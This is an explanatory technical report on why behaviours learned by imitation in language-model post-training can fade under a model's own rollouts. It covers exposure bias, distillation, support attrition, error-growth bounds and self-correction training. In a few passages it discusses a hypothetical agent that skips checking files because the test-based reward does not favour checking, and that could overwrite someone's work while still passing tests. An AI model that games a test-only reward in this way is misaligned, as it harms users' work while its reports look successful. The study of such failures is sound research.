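# Stage mismatch in language model post-training: why imitated behaviour fails under the model's own rollouts, and how to diagnose the loss

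## Post-training stages and the behaviour lost between them

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which is called pretraining. Its developers then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training, a series of shorter stages. The model usually starts by imitating supplied examples, then moves on to reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Sometimes a behaviour that the model imitated well turns out to be unreliable or missing once it works from its own output. One way this happens is stage mismatch, in which the behaviour depended on conditions that ended with the stage in which the model learned it.

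### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already in place. The probability of a whole output $y$ of length $T$ is the product of these steps, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

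Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule of this kind a policy, and their other terms also apply to language models. The state is the prompt and everything produced so far, including tool outputs. The action is the next token or, for an agent, the next tool call. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a rollout is a trajectory that the model generates by continuing from its own earlier tokens and actions. Rollouts of the current model are on-policy data, while all other data is off-policy, including text from people, a stronger model or an older version of the same model.

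Training always changes how likely a model is to take an action in a particular state. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) gives the example of a number that follows a sound chain of reasoning and the same number after an inconsistent one. The target token is the same, but the two updates change different parts of the policy. A model can therefore learn an action thoroughly in one set of states and hardly at all in another.

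### What each stage trains on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the tokens in supplied examples. If $d_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of states in the dataset and $y^\star$ the token that the example has at state $s$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \sum_{s} d_{\text{data}}(s)\,\log \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid s)}$$

The model does not affect $d_{\text{data}}$. At every position it receives the example's own prefix, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing.

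Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In its common offline form, best known through direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers collect the pairs before training starts, so errors that appear only in the model's own rollouts may go uncorrected.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces rollouts, each rollout is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program computes the score. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, lists unit tests and exact-match checks as typical examples. Most studies of the subject use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same question and favours those that score above the group's average.

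*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the 7B Olmo 3 family, in which the Think and Instruct models went through SFT, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO, while the RL-Zero models went straight to RL. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a similar three-stage order for an Arabic-centric model, with a preference-based middle stage intended to correct a failure that SFT had introduced. Each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved parameters) of the previous one. According to *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), however, the RL stage trains on new rollouts and typically does not reuse the demonstrations. An imitated behaviour then no longer has direct support from the examples that taught it.

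An agent may be trained with SFT to check a file before editing it, using demonstrations from a stronger model. In each demonstration, the stronger model finds the right settings file at the first attempt, opens it, reads it and changes one line. The student therefore learns to open the file in contexts that contain only the stronger model's steps and no failed searches. When the student works alone, it may search the wrong folder, get an error, search again and receive forty lines of results that include a fragment of the file. No demonstration contains a context like this, so the SFT loss did not measure whether the student would open the file or treat the fragment as enough and edit without opening it.

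RL does cover this messy context, because the student's own actions produce it. But if the reward depends only on whether the final tests pass, and edits made without checking pass as often as careful ones, the reward does not favour checking. In deployment, the student again works from its own history, with nobody correcting it.

The gap between reference contexts and self-generated ones is usually called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, and claims that a model trained with uniform SFT never learns to recover from failure. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since demonstrations can include mistakes and their repair, but it fits the example above, where every demonstration went right the first time. Early mistakes can also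 push the model further from familiar states, so errors may grow over a long rollout.

### Distillation and the two directions of KL divergence

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. The usual measure of how far apart the two are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions $a$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

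KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions; forward KL puts the teacher first and reverse KL puts the student first. Suppose that in some state the teacher opens the file half the time and runs a search the other half, while the student opens the file 99% of the time. Forward KL is then about 1.61 (in natural logarithms) and reverse KL about 0.64. Forward KL heavily penalises the student for neglecting the search, while reverse KL penalises it less because nearly everything the student does is something the teacher also does. Swapping the two distributions swaps the figures, so a student that searches half the time when the teacher almost never would has a high reverse KL. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls reverse KL mode-seeking because it puts little direct pressure on the student to cover teacher options that the student does not explore.

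SFT minimises the forward KL from the data to the model, because this KL equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The blogger nrehiew gives the derivation in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*.

Off-policy distillation uses rollouts from the teacher, often with forward KL. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the rollout and the teacher scores it or supplies next-token probabilities along it, often with reverse KL, as *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. These KL directions are conventional but not required. Nie, for example, writes the on-policy loss with the teacher's distribution first. If a behaviour has to survive in the student's own contexts, the source of the states matters more directly than the KL direction. Song and Zheng (2026) base their case for on-policy distillation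 on that source in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, because fixed demonstrations differ from the histories that a deployed model encounters.

### The two forms of stage mismatch

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines stage mismatch as a difference between the conditions under which a stage induces a behaviour and the conditions under which the behaviour must later operate. The survey, which sorts training methods by who produced the trajectories, distinguishes stage mismatch from undertraining. For example, more epochs on the same demonstrations would not obviously help the agent with the wrong folder.

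Their definition covers two cases. In the first, behaviour that a model learned by imitating trajectories may fail when the model acts under its own policy. In the second, behaviour that RL has improved may not survive transfer to a later student model or a different deployment setting. This report covers the first case.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list stage mismatch alongside several related faults. One is a poorly calibrated transition, in which SFT was either too weak or so strong and narrow that RL inherits brittle patterns. In practice, this fault is hard to distinguish from stage mismatch, because narrow demonstrations can easily produce a mismatch too. Zhao and colleagues name the mechanism but do not test it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

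### Failure at handoff and loss during RL

An imitated behaviour can be lost at two points. It may fail at handoff, when the SFT checkpoint first generates its own rollouts and before any further training, or it may appear in those rollouts and fade during RL. The two losses need different remedies, but testing only the final model doesn't reveal which one occurred.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) measured the average reverse KL between a 4B-parameter student and its teacher on contexts the student itself reached while attempting 100 software-engineering tasks. As SFT went on, the divergence fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. The paper interprets this to mean that the expert's trajectories do not cover the states the trained student visits. The rise fits that interpretation, but the student still ended up much closer to its teacher than it began,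 and a divergence averaged over all tokens does not show whether any particular behaviour failed.

Both moments appear in an experiment by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*. They trained a 7B vision-language model to use two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs code. They used three SFT datasets of 2,000 trajectories each. Tool-using examples contained one call in Low, two or three in Medium, and four or more in High. They then trained each SFT model with the same 32 GRPO updates, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives percentages over five benchmarks.

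| SFT data | Accuracy after SFT, tools on | Accuracy after SFT, tools off | Accuracy after RL, tools on | Rollouts with a tool call, after SFT | Rollouts with a tool call, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.34 | 59.65 | 67.67 | 67.72 | 75.04 |
| Medium | 47.43 | 62.14 | 67.66 | 58.50 | 20.82 |
| High | 43.45 | 63.52 | 66.24 | 50.60 | 5.38 |

The High model already used tools poorly when SFT ended. It called them in half its rollouts, but access to tools lowered its accuracy by 20 points. RL then eliminated most of the tool calls, while accuracy rose by almost 23 points. A developer who only counted tool calls would blame RL for the loss, but comparing accuracy with and without tools at the SFT checkpoint would have revealed that the useful part of the behaviour was missing before RL began. The SFT checkpoint therefore needs its own test. These figures do not establish that exposure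 bias caused the problem, since the demonstrations themselves may have taught poor tool use.

A model can also lose a behaviour during RL after it has already practised that behaviour on its own states. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with an agent that had been through both SFT and RL for an image-cropping tool and trained it further on 1,200 questions about spatial relations. The share of rollouts that used the tool fell from about 20% early in the run to about 2% by step 80, while accuracy on the validation benchmark rose to 59.2%. A lack of practice on self-generated contexts is unlikely to explain the decline in tool use.

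Whether such a decline counts as damage depends on what the behaviour was for. The High model did better without most of its tool calls. But an agent that stops checking files may also pass more tests and still overwrite somebody's work in a case the tests did not cover.

Training on off-policy data exposes a behaviour to mismatch, but the behaviour is not normally lost. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks behaviours introduced by SFT data across the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model family, after SFT, DPO and RL. Some grew stronger and some weaker, and the researchers could not predict the pattern, but in general the behaviours did not disappear. In the experiments of *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned off-policy methods recovered the abilities of several expert teachers about as well as on-policy distillation did.

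### Effective support and support attrition

Zhao and colleagues also supply a way to write down what a stage has lost. They begin with occupancy, the share of a policy's steps in which it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, averaged over prompts $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_x$ and over the policy's rollouts. With every position in a rollout weighted equally, it is

$$d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{D}_x}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\; a_t = a\}\right]$$

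where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the pair occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Almost any token has some tiny probability in almost any state, so asking what a model could possibly do leads nowhere. Effective support keeps only the pairs that occur with at least a chosen frequency $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{E}_\epsilon(\pi; \mathcal{D}_x) = \{(s,a) : d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{D}_x}(s,a) \ge \epsilon\}$$

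Support attrition is the set of pairs that were in effective support under the policy $\pi_0$ before a stage and are no longer there under the policy $\pi_1$ after it:

$$\mathcal{A}_\epsilon = \{(s,a) : d^{\pi_0}_{\mathcal{D}_x}(s,a) \ge \epsilon > d^{\pi_1}_{\mathcal{D}_x}(s,a)\}$$

In the file-checking example, with $\epsilon$ set at 0.01, suppose that before RL the agent faces an unread file in 5% of its steps and opens it in 60% of those cases, giving an occupancy of 0.03. If RL cuts the 60% to 10%, occupancy drops to 0.005 and the state-action pair leaves effective support. The behaviour has lost availability, the probability of the wanted action once the agent is in the state. If the 60% stays intact but the agent now faces an unread file in only 1% of its steps, occupancy drops to 0.006 and the pair also leaves effective support. Here the behaviour has lost reachability, the frequency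 with which rollouts arrive at the state. If RL instead cuts the 60% to 25% and the agent still faces unread files in 5% of its steps, occupancy is 0.0125. This is above the threshold, so the formula registers no attrition even though the agent checks less than half as often as before.

Catastrophic forgetting is an older and broader term for any serious loss of earlier ability through later training. It can happen either through attrition or through a harmful shift of probability among actions that all stay in effective support, as in the fall to 25%. It can also happen without a switch from supplied contexts to the model's own. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later, harmless SFT can erase a behaviour that earlier training had instilled.

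The usual measure of forgetting can also miss this kind of loss. Nie defines forgetting as the score on a task before training minus the score after it. In his small experiment, a deliberately harsh SFT run lowered a 0.6B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.436 to 0.364, which is clearly forgetting by that definition. For the High model of Hu and colleagues, the same subtraction gives a negative number because the score improved, even though tool use fell by nine-tenths during that stage.

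The formulas define effective support precisely, but Zhao and colleagues present their framework as a way to compare methods and leave open how to measure effective support in practice. One obstacle is that an exact context of several thousand tokens almost never occurs twice, so a practical test has to group states by type, and somebody has to choose the groups as well as $\epsilon$. Researchers have so far measured simpler stand-ins from samples. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), for instance, counts the questions on which a model produces a verified success before and after RL, and finds that losses outnumber gains. Such a count checks only outcomes, so it would include an agent that fixes the settings file without ever opening it.

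## Estimating how imitation errors grow over a long rollout

A model that imitates its demonstrations well still makes occasional mistakes, and in a rollout each mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. Imitation learning researchers, who mostly worked on driving, robots and games before language models, have derived how much the resulting errors can grow. They call the source of the demonstrations the expert and the model that imitates it the learner.

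### The quadratic bound and the linear one

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave a bound on the cost of imitation that grows with the square of the rollout's length. Take a rollout of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. In the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action with average probability $\varepsilon$ (an error rate here, unrelated to the occupancy threshold of effective support). With $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^\star$ for the expert, the bound is

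$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. As long as the learner has copied every action, it is in a state that the expert would also have reached, so the error rate measured on the demonstrations applies. If $\varepsilon_t$ is that rate at step $t$, the learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on it may face states unlike any in the demonstrations. Nothing is known about what it does there, so the proof assumes the worst, which is full cost at that step and at every later one:

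$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

Some problems are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of 1% on correct inputs, the learner would make one mistake in 100 steps if its inputs were always corrected. When it works from its own predictions, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes.

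The same paper derives the linear bound. Imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the switch one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total when the expert handles everything after it. Getting from a rollout that is all expert to one that is all learner takes $T$ such moves, so

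$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches on its own. It can be far higher than $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the demonstrations. To lower $\varepsilon'$, the learner has to train on its own states with the expert's actions as labels, as it does in DAgger. The learner must also be able to fit the expert's actions on all the states DAgger collects.

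The bound is linear only if $u$ is small, meaning that the expert could take over after a bad action and recover within a few steps. An agent that opens the wrong file loses a step or two. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a file may have lost the rest of the task, in which case $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Training on the learner's own states can make such mistakes rarer but can't reduce the damage each one does.

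### A rollout of 100 steps

Both bounds describe worst cases. A small model with two conditions, on the demonstrated path and off it, gives averages instead. At each step an agent on the path leaves it with probability $\varepsilon$, and an agent off the path returns with probability $r$. The probability of being off the path after step $t$ is then

$$q_t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^t\right]$$

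and the sum of $q_t$ over all steps is the expected number of steps off the path.

If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the path at each of 100 steps, it stays on the path throughout with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If it can never return, it spends about 37 steps off the path on average. A 20% chance of returning at each step reduces the average to about 4.6 steps.

| Chance of leaving per step | Chance of returning per step | Steps off the path, of 100 | Steps off the path, of 1,000 |
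|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37.2 | 901 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 21.5 | 802 |
| 1% | 2% | 23.1 | 323 |
| 1% | 5% | 14.1 | 164 |
| 1% | 20% | 4.6 | 47 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 2.3 | 24 |

If an agent cannot recover from errors, giving it a 2% chance per step of returning to the path helps nearly as much over 100 steps as halving its error rate, and far more over 1,000 steps. In a long rollout, the share of steps off the path settles at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+r)$, which depends only on the ratio of the error rate $\varepsilon$ to the recovery rate $r$. Doubling the recovery rate therefore reduces this share exactly as much as halving the error rate, but developers usually track only the error rate.

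The table also shows where the quadratic bound stops being informative. At a 1% error rate and 100 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, which is the length of the entire rollout. Growth is quadratic only early on, while most rollouts have not yet gone wrong. For example, with an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the average number of steps off the path from 4.9 to 18.8. Growth later slows because few rollouts are still on the path. Kääriäinen's formula is the same sum with $r$ equal to $\varepsilon$, which amounts to assuming that only a second error can undo the first.

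The linear bound is tighter. If an expert who took over after a mistake would also return to the path with probability 0.2 per step, it would spend five steps off the path on average, so $u$ is 5. If the learner matches the expert once it is off the path, $\varepsilon'$ is at most 1% and the bound is 5, close to the 4.6 in the table.

However, recovery does not raise the 0.37 chance of getting through the rollout without a lapse. If a single lapse is enough to do the harm, as when an agent overwrites somebody's work, that chance matters more than the time spent off the path.

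The model also assumes that an agent's earlier errors stop affecting it once it returns to the path, which is doubtful for language agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that the next action depends on the whole history, including earlier turns and the agent's own thoughts, so the shift away from the training data extends beyond the state of the codebase. An agent can restore every file it damaged and still have the failed attempt in its context.

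### When imitation avoids the quadratic penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how well a learner will do after training on $n$ demonstrations with log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a rollout can earn and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could end up with. For an expert that always acts the same way in a given state, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

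$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the rollout does not appear. If the task pays a single reward of 1 for passing the final tests, $R$ is 1 and longer tasks need no more demonstrations. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

The proof counts rollouts that contain any disagreement, whereas the classical proof counts wrong steps. The learner and the expert produce the same trajectory until they first disagree, so a disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is in control. Demonstrations therefore provide information about how often the learner's own rollouts will go wrong. Each rollout that goes wrong can lose at most $R$. In the 100-step example, 63% of rollouts contain a disagreement, which caps the average loss at 63 steps. The actual average without recovery is 37 steps.

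This argument counts every failed rollout as a total loss and shows only that failures become rare as demonstrations accumulate. It does not address recovery from mistakes, and the numbers in the table still apply to a developer who has measured a 1% error rate. But it no longer follows that imitation must need quadratically many demonstrations on long tasks, or that training on the learner's own states is more efficient in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which mistakes are easy to correct, yet no method achieves a shortfall smaller than order $T/n$, whether it trains on demonstrations alone or on the learner's own states.

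Language model post-training only partly meets the conditions for this result. Transformers meet one condition by using the same parameters at every step, so $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with length. Another condition is that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, which seems unlikely when a small student imitates a much larger teacher. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how one measures the misfit. With log loss, the guarantee remains free of $T$ if the best available student is close to the teacher over whole trajectories. If that student is close only in average error per step, the factor of $T$ returns in the paper's analysis of imitation with a simple error count.

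If the expert samples its actions and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can rise back to order $T^2$, even for methods that train on the learner's own states. The number is linear in $T$ again if no single action changes the expected outcome by much.

Foster and colleagues also give a two-step example in which training on the learner's own states works much better than pure imitation. The expert's first move is very complicated, but the second move can repair any error in the first. Pure imitation has to learn the complicated move, while a learner that practises from its own states can skip it and learn the repair. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but a student that cannot match its teacher's first guess and has to search instead is in much the same position.

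In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the learner has the same architecture as the expert, so it can represent the expert. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length in the one language task, where a small GPT-2 model had to complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, and the expert's weights did grow with length in a way that fits. The explanation is reasonable, though the size of the weights is only a proxy for difficulty. Even if it is right, people training agents may see the same growth, because longer agent tasks tend to be harder too.

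### Evidence from language models

Whether language models behave like the agent that returns or the one that never does is an empirical question, and the older evidence conflicts. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) compared how a Transformer trained on Wikipedia continued real articles and its own output. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have widened as the prefix grew. Real prefixes improved the automatic scores by only about 1%, and the gap did not clearly widen as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 words. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context.

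The researchers then damaged the prefixes on purpose. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered one quality score by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. They call this self-recovery.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion using GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and completions of up to 512 tokens. Their stand-in for the expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They summed the KL divergence between the two models along GPT-2's own output and compared it with what the error rate on real text would predict if errors did not build up. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. It exceeded the prediction by about 39% with ordinary sampling, 61% when the model always took the most probable token, and 70% with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence.

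In the worst case, the accumulated error could exceed the prediction by a factor of up to 512, but the measured factor was at most about 1.7. The error had a quadratic term, but even at full length it was smaller than the linear one. This mostly linear growth also makes the two papers easier to reconcile. If the 39% built up in proportion to length, it would have been around 5% after 60 tokens, which is close to the range He and colleagues examined, although the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

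The expert in the second study is also imperfect. It is a fine-tuned GPT-2 that learned from real articles, so its probabilities in the middle of a repetitive, degenerate passage are extrapolations. Some of the excess may come from the expert's errors on such text.

They found that perplexity, the usual summary of loss on held-out text, tracked the average error per step almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997) but was only loosely related to the accumulated error per token (0.40). This bears directly on SFT. Foster and colleagues found held-out log loss to be a good guide to rollout reward on the walking robot, so held-out loss is not always a weak guide to rollouts, but of these two cases, only the one where it was weak involves open-ended text.

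Neither study offers much evidence about agents. Free text about an air marshal can go in many acceptable directions, and a model that drifts into another topic has in a sense recovered. A running calculation has only one correct value at each step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them each turn to look up a word and add its value to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that, much higher than the model's first-step performance suggests.

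To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction was wrong, then tested turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly, so an inherited wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were close to perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes. In the two-condition model, this means that $\varepsilon$ is not constant, because each mistake raises the chance of another, even after the model returns to the path.

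Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to aim at the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context may help. Removing the history also helped models without thinking, which gives the second explanation some support. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

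The task is artificial, as the authors acknowledge, but they report the same failure on three agent benchmarks. The thinking result is encouraging because it shows that vulnerability to one's own errors is not a fixed property of language models. It also means that figures from GPT-2 cannot be assumed to hold for a current reasoning model. The result does not show which part of the training removed the vulnerability.

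In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the 4B coding agent's divergence from its teacher rose to about 0.126 late in SFT, but stayed near 0.10 when teacher and student took turns within the training rollouts. The linear bound predicts a difference in this direction. However, the measurement averages over whole rollouts, so it cannot show whether the divergence grew over the course of a rollout.

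### What to estimate before training

A developer can roughly estimate the parameters of the two-condition model using a pilot model, either an earlier checkpoint or the base model after brief SFT on part of the data. The horizon $T$ should count the decisions at which the behaviour can go wrong. For the agent that is supposed to read a file before editing it, $T$ is perhaps 40 tool calls, not the 20,000 tokens around them. Estimates of $T$ from the demonstrations will often be too low, because failed searches make the student's rollouts longer than the teacher's.

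To estimate the error rate, the developer has the pilot model choose an action at each step of some held-out demonstrations and counts the choices that leave the path. Counting every disagreement with the teacher would overstate the rate, since running two searches in a different order may also be fine. Average loss is a poor substitute because it depends on wording as well as decisions.

Estimating the recovery rate requires contexts that already contain a mistake. The pilot's own failed rollouts are the best source. Inserting typical mistakes into good demonstrations, much as Sinha and colleagues did, is quicker, but those mistakes may not resemble the ones the model makes. The estimate is the number of returns divided by the number of steps spent off the path. A precise estimate takes more data than one might expect. Ten returns in 50 such steps suggest a rate of 20%, but the 95% interval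 runs from roughly 11% to 33%. In the 100-step example, that interval corresponds to between 3 and 8 steps off the path.

It is also necessary to count the failed calls and wrong guesses that the expert repairs in the demonstrations. If there are none, any ability to recover must come from pretraining or an earlier stage. In that case, it is worth measuring the recovery rate before and after the pilot's SFT, because a decline will not show up in the SFT loss. If SFT on flawless demonstrations halved an agent's error rate from 2% to 1% but cut its recovery rate from 20% to 5%, its held-out loss would probably improve, but it would spend about 14 of 100 steps off the path instead of 9.

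## Checking what the demonstrations assume

A demonstration can be correct at every step and still teach behaviour the learner cannot sustain. In the file-checking example, the stronger model opened the right settings file on its first attempt. That was sensible if it had already seen a list of the files, but a student without the list learns to guess. Demonstrations can also depend on the particular mistakes they repair and on the demonstrator's style of reasoning. A developer can check for all of these dependencies before training starts.

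### Mistakes that the learner no longer makes

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem early and clearly. The models in the paper answer a question, are told to fix any error, and answer again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right, so the model has to judge that for itself.

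The supervised baselines were trained on two-attempt traces that Gemini 1.5 Flash produced on MATH, a set of competition problems. STaR used only traces in which the second attempt corrected a wrong first one, and repeated sampling and training for three rounds. Pair-SFT paired wrong answers with correct answers to the same problems and trained once. Each baseline also had an extended version that added examples in which both answers were correct. The table gives percentages of all test problems and includes SCoRe, the RL method that Kumar and colleagues propose.

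| Model | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, extended | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

With Pair-SFT, the model's second attempt gains 1.8 points instead of losing 11.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from turning fewer correct answers into wrong ones, and the model corrected hardly any more of its wrong answers. With the extended data, its second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

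Kumar and colleagues then tracked how often the Pair-SFT model corrected first attempts from two sources as training progressed. On a fixed set of first attempts written by the base model, the correction rate rose, slightly even on held-out problems. The rate fell substantially when the model corrected first attempts it had just written. No stronger teacher was involved. The wrong answers in the training data came from the same model before training, and training apparently changed its answers enough that the old mistakes were a poor guide to the new ones.

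The code experiments show the same pattern. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. On HumanEval, where each model repairs its own programs, the published figures imply that the base model fixed 17% of its wrong first attempts and the Pair-SFT model only 10%. HumanEval has just 164 problems, so these rates represent only 13 and 7 repairs. A model's own failures are also probably harder for it to repair than another model's, because they cluster on problems it cannot solve. That could explain why both models did worse on their own programs, but not why the same training raised one rate and lowered the other. The training problems were more like those in the PaLM 2 test than those in HumanEval, which may partly explain the opposite effects, so the maths comparison is cleaner.

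Training on fresh attempts removes this mismatch but leaves another problem, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. When they ran ordinary RL on the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not widen. A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and leaving it unchanged, and their models drifted towards the second option.

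SCoRe uses two stages of RL to discourage this. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty holds the first attempt close to the base model's. First attempts therefore keep their usual errors, and the model can earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

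$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so the model's reward is 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. They don't credit the bonus to the first attempt, which removes an obvious incentive to get that attempt wrong.

After this training, the model's second attempts scored 4.4 points higher on MATH than its first attempts. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. On HumanEval the gain was 12.2 points, and the model fixed about 32% of its own wrong programs.

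The paper reports a headline improvement of 15.6 points over the base model on MATH, but 14.4 of those points come from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of wrong first answers that the model repaired rose only from 9.5% to 14.5%. Kumar and colleagues claim that theirs is the first method to achieve a clearly positive gain without outside feedback, which is plausible for 2024. Later models may be less vulnerable to the problem. The Qwen3 thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025 kept their accuracy after a history of wrong answers, although the test did not require them to repair anything.

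### Knowledge that the learner does not have

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner will treat its own guesses as evidence when it imitates an expert who knows something the learner cannot see.

Suppose a settings file is equally likely to be in folder A or folder B. The expert knows which and works in the right folder 90% of the time, whatever happened before. An attempt in the right folder fails half the time for unrelated reasons, and an attempt in the wrong folder always fails. The learner doesn't know where the file is and happens to start in folder A.

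When an expert works in A in the demonstrations, the odds are 9 to 1 that the file is there. A model that learns to predict the demonstrations will learn this inference, because it makes the expert's next steps easier to predict. The inference fails when the model itself chose A without knowing where the file was, but its context looks just like one from the demonstrations.

Let $\theta$ be the folder that holds the file, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens afterwards. The two ways of updating are

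$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The first rule is right for an expert's action and the second for the learner's own. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that somebody set the action without knowing $\theta$, so the action carries no information about $\theta$ and its term drops out. The learner can still learn from the result. In the example, each choice of A multiplies the odds for A by 9 under the first rule, and each failure halves them under both rules.

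| After | Probability of A, own choice counted as evidence | Probability of A, own choice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing A | 90% | 50% |
| The first failure | 82% | 33% |
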